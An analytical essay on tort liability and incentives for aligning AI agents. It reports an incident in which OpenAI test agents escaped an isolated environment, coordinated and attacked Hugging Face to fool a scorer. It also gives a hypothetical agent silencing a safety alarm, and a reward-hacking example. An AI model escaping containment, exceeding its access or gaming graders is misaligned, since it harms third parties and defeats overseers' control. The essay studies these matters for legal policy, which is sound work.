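# Can tort liability push developers to invest in the alignment of autonomous AI agents?

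## Tort claims and autonomous agents

Tort law lets a person who has suffered a wrongful injury sue whoever caused it, usually for money. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as a driver running over a cyclist while looking at a phone, or a surgeon amputating the wrong leg. The money is mainly meant to compensate the victim, but the prospect of having to pay also deters carelessness.

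An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. Agents sometimes do harmful things that nobody asked for. If developers have to pay for the harm, they may spend more on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ramakrishnan describes US regulation of AI models before their release as "anemic" and concludes that, until that changes, tort law will largely govern the most advanced AI development by default.

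### What an injured person has to prove

Most suits over accidents allege negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff, the person suing, must establish five things:

- Duty: the defendant had an obligation to take care not to injure people like the plaintiff.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have.
- Factual cause: without the breach, the harm would not have happened.
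- Scope of liability: the harm came from the kind of risk that made the conduct careless in the first place, and was not some freakish consequence of it.
- Damage: the plaintiff suffered a loss of a kind that courts compensate.

(The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, counts four, because it treats the two causal requirements as one.)

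Under the model rules that the law firm Whitfield & Eddy reprints, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care. The duty doesn't depend on a contract. As an article in Lawfare explains, a company owes it to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, so AI developers already have considerable exposure to liability. The requirement of damage can be harder to meet. Courts readily compensate physical injuries and property damage, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses such as lost revenue. Much of the harm that software agents can do to people is purely economic.

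Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Its best-known form is products liability, the rules that make sellers and distributors pay for harm caused by defective products. The plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. CALI's textbook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints the standard definitions, which cover three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product unreasonably unsafe. It has a warning defect when the same is true of reasonable instructions or warnings.

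What a plaintiff must prove depends on whether the alleged defect is in manufacturing or design. In 1999 a Texas builder's new Ford pickup came apart at the rear axle and hit two parked cars. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. The court reasoned that without this requirement, jurors might have been faulting the design, and a design claim requires proof that a safer design was available.

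A defect in an AI agent will usually count as a design defect. Every copy of a model contains the same learned numbers, so a copy that misbehaves is normally identical to the ones that don't, and it hasn't departed from a specification as a badly made bolt has. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, the law professor Herbosch (2025) likewise writes that most harmful AI outputs come from training and that courts usually treat them as design defects. Herbosch proposes changing the law so that courts treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect instead. For now, "strict" products liability is much less strict than its name suggests when the product is an agent, because the definitions of design and warning defects both depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable, and juries answer similar questions in negligence cases.

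### Whose tort law

American tort law varies by state. Judges in each state developed most of it case by case, as common law, and legislatures have since added statutes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health*, people who allege injuries from health-related AI rely primarily on state statutes and state common law. The European Union, by contrast, has a product liability directive that applies to all its member states.

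A set of books called the Restatements loosely unifies American tort law. The American Law Institute, a private body of scholars, lawyers and judges founded in 1923, writes them to distil the decisions of many courts into model rules. The Restatements are not law, but judges generally find them persuasive and sometimes adopt a rule outright, according to H2O's casebook page *Restatement (Second) of Torts on Risk-Utility Balancing*. The vast majority of states adopted the second Restatement's 1965 rule of strict liability for defective products. The third edition is still incomplete, and courts continue to use the second alongside it.

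The editions differ on the role of foreseeability, which means whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated this kind of harm. The part of the third Restatement that the Institute adopted in 2010, as Steenson (2023) describes it, moves foreseeability from the decision about duty to the decision about breach. It also replaces "proximate cause" with "scope of liability". The first change is important for AI because judges decide duty and juries usually decide breach. In a state that follows the newer rule, a developer who argues that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour will more often have to make that argument to a jury.

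In October 2024, the American Law Institute's council approved *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to derive principles for AI harms from existing tort doctrine. Works of this type mostly address legislatures and agencies, but according to the Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, they can also address courts when an area is so new that little law exists.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

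*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a vending machine with a spam filter. The vending machine's programmer specifies that it will release a can when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. The spam filter's makers instead supply examples of spam and ordinary mail, and the filter develops its own rules for telling them apart, which often nobody could state.

Today's AI agents are built around a model, a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. The developer first trains the model on enormous amounts of text, then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer chooses the tasks and the scoring, but training reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour the developer would have forbidden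 if anyone had thought of it. In an old example of what researchers call reward hacking, an agent in a boat-racing video game learned to circle and collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

Conduct is misaligned when it departs from what the developer and users intended or goes outside the limits they set. It need not involve malice or anything like it. Emergent misbehaviour is harmful misaligned conduct that nobody programmed or requested and that arose from training or from the pursuit of a goal. It is awkward for tort law, which developed around careless people and badly built objects. In the boat's case, any carelessness lay in a scoring rule that probably looked fine when someone wrote it.

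### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the problems that followed came from an experimental model that the company never intended to release. Lawyers use the term "internal deployment" for a developer's own use or testing of a model that it has not sold or released. OpenAI ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, in an isolated environment it had designed to keep them off the internet.

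The agents left messages for one another on an improvised message board, got out onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the two organisations identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board and 700 that went on to join the attack. The attack itself lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a suit against OpenAI over the incident. Hugging Face's reconstruction runs from 9 to 13 July and covers about 17,600 actions, because it includes the agents' preparations on a third party's systems.

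Hugging Face, working backwards from logs, inferred that the agents were after the test's solutions. METR and Redwood's account is probably better, because they could read the agents' written reasoning. They found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so as to fool it into accepting them. The effort was wasted because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to defeat. OpenAI also found that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on, while some others declined to take part.

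Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, though it did not know whose. OpenAI then asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. One of its teams had seen both the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening.

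The reported harm was modest, and no one was hurt. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models that users download. A later summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), narrowed the customer content to five datasets, apparently all connected with this kind of hacking test, plus some operational records. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists.

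A negligence claim over the incident would be stronger on breach and factual cause than on damage. OpenAI has itself supplied much of the argument on the first two. It had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run them on these evaluations, and it says the current version of the monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. California also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The damage is mostly staff time and clean-up costs, which a defendant would call economic loss. A products liability claim would have little basis, because OpenAI had not sold the model that carried out most of the attack.

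### A fire in a factory

The second example is hypothetical and has the opposite structure. A company (the developer) trains a maintenance agent to maximise uptime, the share of hours that machines are running, and sells it to a factory (the deployer), which puts it to work. The agent can reschedule repairs, order parts and change settings in the monitoring software. One machine has a temperature alarm that stops the line several times a week, and it is nearly always a false alarm. Nobody has told the agent to interfere with alarms, but in training it scored better when lines kept moving, and one night it silences this alarm. The machine overheats and catches fire, burning a worker and damaging the building next door.

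The damage here is of the most traditional kind, and there was a sale, but nearly everything else is open to dispute. The developer can say that the factory gave the agent access to safety settings, and the factory can say that no one warned it. An engineer might have been able to prevent the agent from changing the alarms at little cost, or might have found that half of the agent's useful work involved adjusting them. The neighbour, who bought nothing and had never heard of the agent, has to find out which of these accounts is true.

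### From an injury to a safety budget

A fire or a break-in will lead a developer to spend more on alignment only if several conditions hold, and most of them can fail independently.

1. The agent's conduct has to cause a loss that courts compensate. The burnt worker's injury qualifies easily; a week spent replacing passwords may not.
2. The victim has to learn whose agent it was. Hugging Face did not know until OpenAI contacted it about the credentials, four days after its own announcement.
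3. Some legal doctrine has to make the developer answerable, through a design defect, a missing warning or plain carelessness, even though the behaviour surprised the people who trained the agent. For agents that a developer never sold, the doctrine has to work without a sale.
4. The plaintiff has to prove it, which means showing what the developer did wrong, and that the harm followed from it, inside a system that few outsiders can inspect.
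5. The award has to come somewhere near the size of the harm, and the developer has to be able to pay it. A company that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, has nothing more to fear from a larger award.
6. The developer has to see all this coming and find that prevention costs less than the claims. Where the expected claims are cheaper, as Herbosch points out, a company may simply forgo the extra safety.
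7. It has to respond by improving the agent. It could instead buy insurance, rewrite its contracts or withdraw the product. It could also stop looking for problems, and Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models.
8. The spending has to change what agents do. OpenAI had already invested substantially in monitoring its models' reasoning before July 2026.

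## How the prospect of damages changes what a developer spends

When the maintenance agent sets fire to the building next door, the neighbour bears the loss unless someone makes the developer pay. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and their standard remedy is to charge it to whoever caused it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that for AI the charge should be damages. A tax on AI risk would be hard to set because nobody can estimate how much risk a particular decision at an AI lab adds, whereas governments can tax carbon dioxide because economists can estimate the harm from one more tonne. But once an agent has injured someone, the injury can often be traced to a particular company.

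The factory could also have prevented the fire by keeping the agent away from the alarms. Herbosch argues that the developer should usually pay the damages, because it chose the training data, design and safeguards and can therefore generally reduce the risk most cheaply. Economists call such a party the least-cost avoider. The argument is weaker when users know the danger and can act on it, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate.

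### The developer's calculation

Suppose that a developer cares only about money and has to decide how much to spend on safety. Call the amount x. It includes the salaries and computing power that go into safety work, and also the revenue that the company gives up by releasing an agent later or with fewer powers. The developer chooses x to make this total as small as possible:

x + q · p(x) · min(L, A)

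Here p(x) is the chance that the agent causes a serious harm, and it falls as x rises. L is the loss in dollars, q is the chance that the victims sue and win, and A is the value of the developer's assets. Victims can't collect more than the developer has, so the most they can recover is min(L, A), the smaller of L and A.

The developer and its potential victims would together do best if the developer minimised x + p(x) · L. This total matches the developer's own only when q is 1 and the developer can pay for the whole loss. A large developer could easily pay for a factory fire that does $20 million of damage, so the problem in such a case is q, because the victims may never identify the developer or may fail to prove their case. In a catastrophe the problem is A, because the loss may be more than the developer can pay.

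In a footnote, Ramakrishnan gives figures for a catastrophe. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of harm, and it can buy one of three safety regimes. The totals below assume that the victims always win their lawsuits.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Total if the developer could pay any award | Total with assets of $5bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
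| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2.01bn | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1.05bn | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $0.4bn | $205m |

A developer that could pay any award would choose the comprehensive regime. The developer with $5 billion stops at the basic regime. Upgrading to the advanced one would cost it another $40 million and save it only $25 million in expected payments, although it would spare the victims $1 billion in expected harm. This is the judgment-proof problem, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in a 1986 article of that name. The problem arises when a company could cause more harm than it could pay for, even if it isn't in financial trouble. Ramakrishnan thinks the worst accidents could bankrupt even the richest developers.

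The developer's spending depends on its stake, q times min(L, A). On these figures, the basic regime is worth buying only if the stake exceeds $1 billion, the advanced regime only if it exceeds $8 billion, and the comprehensive regime only if it exceeds $37.5 billion. A low chance that victims win therefore has the same effect as a shortage of assets. If the developer could pay the full $200 billion but victims won only one time in ten, its stake would be $20 billion and it would choose the advanced regime.

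Because a company can't pay more than its assets, liability also gives it no reason to reduce the damage from an accident that would bankrupt it anyway. In another of Ramakrishnan's illustrations, a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Either accident would bankrupt it, so if it has to pay for harm regardless of how careful it was, it will choose the more profitable release.

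### What a negligence standard changes

Under the rule considered so far, the developer pays for any harm that victims can show its agent caused. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Economists usually define reasonable care by the Hand test, which the federal judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it omitted a precaution that would have cost less than the resulting reduction in expected harm, calculated as the size of the harm multiplied by the drop in its probability.

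The negligence test compares the cost of each additional precaution with the expected harm it prevents, regardless of the defendant's wealth. Going from the basic regime to the advanced one costs $40 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so a developer that stays at the basic regime is negligent. Going on to the comprehensive regime costs another $150 million and prevents another $800 million of expected harm, so stopping at the advanced regime is also negligent.

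A developer that meets the standard pays only for its precautions, but if it falls even slightly short, it faces damages as well. That jump can motivate a company that would otherwise be indifferent. Suppose courts require only the advanced regime. The developer with $5 billion can comply for $50 million, or it can stay at the basic regime and expect to pay $60 million in all. It complies, and so spends more on safety than it would if it were liable for every accident.

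Suppose that courts apply the Hand test correctly and require the comprehensive regime. Complying costs $200 million, while the basic regime still costs $60 million in all, so the developer goes back to the basic regime. On these numbers, the developer invests less in safety than it would under a more lenient standard.

This qualifies Ramakrishnan's conclusion from the example that negligence gives the developer a "significant rational incentive" to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes. Ramakrishnan adds that the strength of the incentive depends on how closely the courts' idea of reasonable care follows the reductions in risk. That is right for the advanced regime, but no refinement of the standard will help with the comprehensive one, because the developer can always buy the basic regime, lose every lawsuit and still expect to come out $140 million ahead. Negligence does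 reduce the assets a developer needs before adopting a safer regime makes financial sense. If courts require the regime in question, the threshold falls from $8 billion to $4 billion for the advanced regime and from $37.5 billion to $30 billion for the comprehensive regime.

Ramakrishnan also argues that a company's lawyers have more influence over its decisions under negligence than under a rule that makes it pay however careful it was. Under negligence, the chief lawyer can tell the company's leaders that following the best practices for testing and safeguards will give them some protection from ruin. Without that argument, more of the decisions pass to businesspeople and programmers, who may worry less about the risk.

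The drawback is that a developer that already meets the standard gains nothing by doing better. Weil makes this the main reason to prefer strict liability: negligence requires only well-established safety practices, while a developer that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to look for new ones. Weil's point is strongest for harms that the developer can afford to pay for, and Ramakrishnan's for harms that it can't, so much of their disagreement comes down to which kind of harm one is more worried about. (Weil would deal with the unaffordable kind through punitive damages and compulsory insurance.)

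### How carefully, and how much

Even careful activities cause some harm, and the total depends on how often people do them. Economists therefore distinguish the level of care from the level of activity. In Ramakrishnan's version of Shavell's usual driving example, a truck driver takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier, which exposes more pedestrians to the small risk that remains even when people drive well. Almost no judge would let a jury find the detour negligent. If drivers were strictly liable, this one would take the detour only if the view was worth more than the added risk.

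For an AI agent, the level of activity is how many customers run it, for how long and on what tasks. Suppose the maintenance agent, after every reasonable precaution, still causes fires that cost the neighbours an average of $200 per factory per year. A strictly liable developer would add $200 a year to the price, and a factory that gained only $150 a year from the agent at the old price would stop using it. A developer that had met a negligence standard would owe the neighbours nothing and could keep the old price. The factory would then keep using the agent, and together the factory and its neighbours would be $50 a year worse off than if it had stopped.

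In a 2026 manuscript discussed by Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that negligence is a poor fit for the most advanced AI because, if current science offers no way to predict or prevent a dangerous behaviour, a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken and will not review the decision to build the system. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model with a large remaining risk can itself be negligent, and cites *Lance v. Wyeth*. In that 2014 case, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or ought to know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

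Ramakrishnan probably has the stronger argument about the decision to release an agent, since any jury can understand the charge "you should never have sold this." It is much harder to imagine a jury finding that a developer should have sold its agent to 8,000 factories instead of 10,000, so the gap remains for decisions about how widely to sell.

Strict liability can also err in the other direction. Some benefits of AI go to people who never pay for it, such as pedestrians whom better self-driving cars will avoid hitting. Herbosch and Ramakrishnan both worry that a developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes, but can't charge for all the benefits, will develop too little AI. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly, as the US Congress already does with billions of dollars, and leaving the developer liable for the harm.

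### What the calculation takes for granted

This assumes that the developer is rational and selfish, that it knows how much each extra dollar reduces the risk, and that courts measure losses correctly. It also leaves out insurance, regulation and the cost of going to court. Some of these simplifications matter less than they seem. Legal fees, for example, increase the developer's stake, because it must pay its lawyers even when it wins.

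Ramakrishnan defends the assumption of rationality by arguing that it holds best for sophisticated companies, and that even imperfectly rational ones should respond when the stakes are enormous. The policy writer Dean Ball takes nearly the opposite view in his Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because the costs are so extreme that managers tend to avoid thinking about them.

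Because of the judgment-proof problem, we should expect much the same behaviour from managers who are thinking clearly. If a company is worth $5 billion, its shareholders lose no more from a $400 billion accident than from a $200 billion one. A company's neglect of catastrophes is therefore only weak evidence that its managers are irrational. Whether they are rational or not, the threat of compensatory damages won't do much to reduce the largest risks.

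### Safety that isn't alignment

Where the incentive does work, it rewards the cheapest way to reduce expected payments, which may have little to do with alignment. After the factory fire, the developer could study why training produced an agent that silences alarms, and then change the training. It could also block the agent's access to the alarm settings, which might take an afternoon. The block prevents the next fire, which is all the neighbour wants, and may well be the better engineering for this one hazard. But the agent is still as inclined to remove whatever interferes with uptime, and it may do so somewhere the developer did not think to block. The developer has a financial reason to fix the training only if blocking one hazard after another costs more than retraining, or if the hazards it missed lead to enough lawsuits.

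Weil concedes a version of this problem. The most cost-effective ways to reduce harms that a company can pay for may not reduce the risk of catastrophe as much. Weil sees no strong reason to expect this, and that view is plausible, since the same flaw in training could cause both small accidents and large ones. But the factory example gives a reason for doubt, because a company can often prevent the small accidents without correcting the flaw.

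A developer can also save money by making itself harder to sue, which reduces q but not p. In Ramakrishnan's example, a company that runs a model on its own servers may have logs showing that a criminal used the model in a cyberattack. If the company instead publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy, the victims will often struggle to prove which model the criminal used. Publishing may therefore be cheaper for the developer even though it is riskier for the public. Under negligence, though, the developer has to consider that a jury might call the riskier release careless.

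### Research that rivals can copy

Developers also have less reason to invest in alignment research because competitors can use the results. Suppose a method for training agents not to cheat on their tasks would cost $100 million to discover and would reduce each of five developers' expected payments by $30 million. The method would be worth $150 million to the industry but only $30 million to any one company, so no company would pay for it if rivals could copy it freely. Even if courts doubled the damages they award, the method would be worth $60 million to each company, which is still less than it would cost.

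A public good is something that many can use and that nobody can easily be made to pay for. Weil, who wants liability at the centre of AI policy, accepts that alignment and safety research has a public goods problem that liability doesn't solve, and suggests prizes, subsidies and direct government funding for it. A developer could try to keep its discoveries secret, but then its rivals' agents would go on causing accidents that the discoveries could have prevented. A negligence rule makes the underinvestment worse, because a developer that already meets the standard of care owes nothing for the accidents that remain, so it would save no damages by finding a new way to prevent them.

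The shortfall is smaller for research that also improves the product. Customers will pay more for an agent that does what they asked, and the first company to offer one has a head start even if others soon catch up. Developers underinvest mainly in research into dangers that customers don't notice or don't suffer from.

### Would developers take care anyway?

Companies also spend on safety because they fear losing customers and breaking regulations, which the calculation leaves out. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that for many widely sold products these fears already give companies most of their incentive to make products safe, and that the costs of liability exceed the small benefit it adds. In 1982 seven people died after taking contaminated Tylenol capsules, and the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. Audi's American sales dropped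 by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, even though the cars may have had no mechanical fault. Polinsky and Shavell also review studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, none of which found a measurable improvement in safety as lawsuits increased.

Polinsky and Shavell estimate that for every dollar victims receive through lawsuits, the two sides and their insurers spend about another dollar on legal and administrative costs. This is a serious objection to liability as a way of compensating people, but a weaker one to liability as a deterrent, because a developer that has to pay two dollars will try to avoid doing so whoever receives them.

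Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that the studies tested only whether products became safer when courts moved from negligence to strict liability for defects. Polinsky and Shavell's argument would also count against negligence suits by customers, and no study has measured how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all. This is the most damaging of their objections, and it leaves both sides with limited evidence on deterrence.

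Goldberg and Zipursky also object that Polinsky and Shavell demand proof that tort law works but largely assume that markets and regulators do. Markets can be slow to respond. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the company recalled them. Lawsuits can also uncover facts that journalists then report and regulators act on, so market pressure and regulation might weaken without them. And if tort law and regulation do duplicate each other, that is as much a reason to abolish the regulation as to abolish the liability.

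The reply also draws on a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who interviewed executives at large firms. Their answers suggested that product liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, but also that court decisions often gave manufacturers no clear idea of what to change. The second finding poses a problem for the calculation above, in which the developer knows exactly what its spending will achieve.

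In a rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell stood by their view that for many products, especially widely sold ones, the benefits of liability are probably smaller than its costs. But they had always made an exception for harm to people who aren't the company's customers. A pizza parlour that loses business when its pizzas poison people probably doesn't lose any when its delivery drivers run over pedestrians. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the spill to $23.6 billion in the next.

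The factory's neighbour is a stranger in this sense, and so was Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into it. Regulation, the other substitute for liability, is also limited for AI, at least in the United States. Polinsky and Shavell's own reasoning therefore supports liability for agents that injure outsiders. Unlike in the pizza parlour example, an agent's attack on a stranger can frighten its developer's customers, who may have given a similar agent access to their own systems. That would give developers a commercial reason to prevent such attacks, or at least those they expect to become public.

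## Design defect: was there a safer way to build the agent?

The factory's neighbour would probably claim that the maintenance agent had a design defect, because every copy the developer sold tended to silence alarms. The neighbour would first have to persuade a judge that the agent is a product. In most states, the neighbour would then have to show that the developer could have built a safer agent without making it much less useful or much more expensive.

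### Is an AI system a product?

The third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but it lets courts include other things, such as electricity, that people distribute and use in a similar way. Courts have generally excluded ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 case that Ramakrishnan cites, two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to apply products liability to the publisher. The court treated aeronautical charts differently, likening them to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product.

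The best-known ruling on AI, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, came from a federal trial judge in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the judge let the strict design-defect claim proceed and rejected the company's categorical argument about software. The judge treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in the app itself, but not where the complaint was about ideas expressed in the conversations. An appeals court will probably never review the ruling, because the judge refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025 (National Law Review) and Character.AI has since settled (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026).

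A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the decisions on ordinary software conflict. In *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), a Missouri appeals court held that a ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023, two trial judges in California disagreed while handling large groups of lawsuits over teenagers' addiction to social media. The federal judge held that certain design features of the platforms count as products. The state judge held that the platforms are not products under California law, but allowed the negligence claims to continue. Ramakrishnan calls the question unsettled.

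Whether software like ChatGPT counts as a product still seemed unsettled in late 2026. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing among other things that ChatGPT can't be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Another federal judge has let a suit over a murder-suicide proceed, but the dispute described in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* was about whether to wait for a similar case in state court, which doesn't bear on what counts as a product.

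Agents should be easier to classify as products than chatbots. Silencing an alarm is not an idea or an expression, so the distinction drawn in *Garcia* favours the neighbour. The developer's better argument is that it sells a service, because the agent runs on the developer's servers and the factory pays by the month. Social media companies made the same argument, and the federal judge in California responded by examining one feature at a time. That approach would suit an agent well, since a court could consider the permissions screen without classifying the whole system.

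In the European Union the neighbour could skip this argument, because the new product liability directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

If an American judge decides that the agent isn't a product, the neighbour can still sue for negligence. Design defect and negligence claims both depend on reasonableness, but losing the design defect claim still puts the neighbour at a disadvantage. The disadvantage is largest in California, where product status would shift part of the burden of proof to the developer and let the jury hear more evidence about later improvements.

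### Risk against usefulness

Most courts judge designs by a risk-utility test. Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the plaintiff must prove that there was a reasonable alternative design. The alternative must have been available when the developer sold the product, and it must be safer overall. A design that would have prevented the plaintiff's harm doesn't qualify if it creates other dangers just as great. The rule also requires that the risk was foreseeable, which is a separate dispute.

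For the maintenance agent, the neighbour could propose at least four alternatives:

- A different reward: the developer could have counted an hour with a silenced alarm as lost uptime, so that silencing alarms never improved the agent's score.
- Further training: after the main training, the developer could have given the agent exercises in which touching a safety setting lowered its score.
- Narrower permissions: the developer could have blocked access to the alarm settings.
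- A confirmation step: the agent could have proposed each change to an alarm and waited for a person to approve it.

The figures below are invented. Suppose the agent, as sold, causes an average of $1,000 in fire damage per factory per year, and 10,000 factories use it for five years.

| Alternative | Damage prevented per factory per year | Cost per factory per year, including lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|
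| Different reward | $700 | $100 |
| Further training | $500 | $40 |
| Narrower permissions | $950 | $200 |
| Confirmation step | $600 | $500 |

Each alternative prevents more damage than it costs, and the neighbour has to prove only one of them. But whether the last two are worth their cost depends heavily on how the factory uses the agent. If the agent saves a factory $20,000 a year and half of that comes from adjusting alarms, blocking access costs $10,000 and no jury should call it reasonable. The confirmation step costs $500 because a supervisor paid $50 an hour spends two minutes on each of 300 requests. Nearly all of those requests concern false alarms, and Herbosch warns of "alert fatigue", in which people who constantly override warnings stop noticing the ones that matter. The step is worth its cost if the supervisor catches 60% of the dangerous changes, which prevents $600 of damage,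 but not if the supervisor catches 40%, which prevents $400.

If nobody can say which of those supervisors is more realistic, the result may depend on who bears the burden of proof. Under the Restatement, the neighbour does. California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reprints, requires the plaintiff to prove only that the defendant made or sold the product and that its design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, what it would have cost, and what other disadvantages it would have had.

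Even if a cheap, safer alternative existed, the jury must also find that omitting it made the agent not reasonably safe. Herbosch suggests comparing the agent's risks with those of the same activity done without AI, though not as the only benchmark. That comparison could help the developer here, since human maintenance crews also silence nuisance alarms. The alternative design can be a product without AI, such as ordinary scheduling software, but it may not count as reasonable if it lacks the advantages the factory bought the agent for.

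### What an ordinary buyer expects

Some courts use the consumer expectations test instead of risk-utility, or alongside it. A product is defective under this test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect. The plaintiff doesn't need to propose another design.

This looks promising for the burnt worker. A factory manager who buys a maintenance agent does not expect it to silence a temperature alarm on an overheating machine, and a jury wouldn't need expert testimony to see that. The developer would answer that ordinary buyers don't yet have settled expectations of AI agents, and that it told them in its sales documents that the agent makes mistakes. Herbosch observes that developers can shape what consumers expect by giving them enough information and warnings.

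California courts would probably not apply the consumer expectations test to AI agents. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver's ankles were crushed when a wheel broke loose in a collision and was driven into the floor of her car. The state's Supreme Court held that the test applies only when everyday experience tells jurors how safely a product should perform, and that a complicated crash did not qualify. This obstacle should weaken as people become more familiar with agents.

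The neighbour has a worse problem because they never bought or used the agent and have no expectations of it. California extended strict products liability to bystanders in 1969, but courts sometimes still judge safety by what the buyer would expect. Ramakrishnan gives the example of *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives*, in which victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of the fertiliser that they said had gone into the bomb. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the claim because the victims couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. By the same reasoning, the neighbour's claim could fail if the factory knew about the agent's habit and didn't mind it.

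The European test avoids this. It is based on the safety that "a person" is entitled to expect, and the neighbour is a person.

### Proving that different training would have worked

A lawyer would find it harder to identify the part of an agent that made it silence an alarm than to point to an axle when arguing that Ford should have used a stronger one. A commentary in the National Law Review predicts that AI developers will argue that design-defect analysis doesn't fit language models, because nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming.

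The plaintiff has to identify a different choice that would have made the agent safer, and people make many choices when they build an agent. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, lists data selection, system design, training, testing and tuning among the steps that humans control. Ramakrishnan accepts that a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, is plausibly part of its design. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that a California law, AB 316, prevents companies from using an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

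The main difficulty is showing what another design choice would have achieved. The best evidence would be an experiment in which an expert takes the same model, changes only the reward or adds only the extra training, and runs both versions on the same maintenance tasks. The expert would have to report how often each version tampered with alarms and how much uptime it delivered, because an agent that is safe only because it does very little is not a reasonable alternative. The expert could use only methods that existed when the developer sold the agent.

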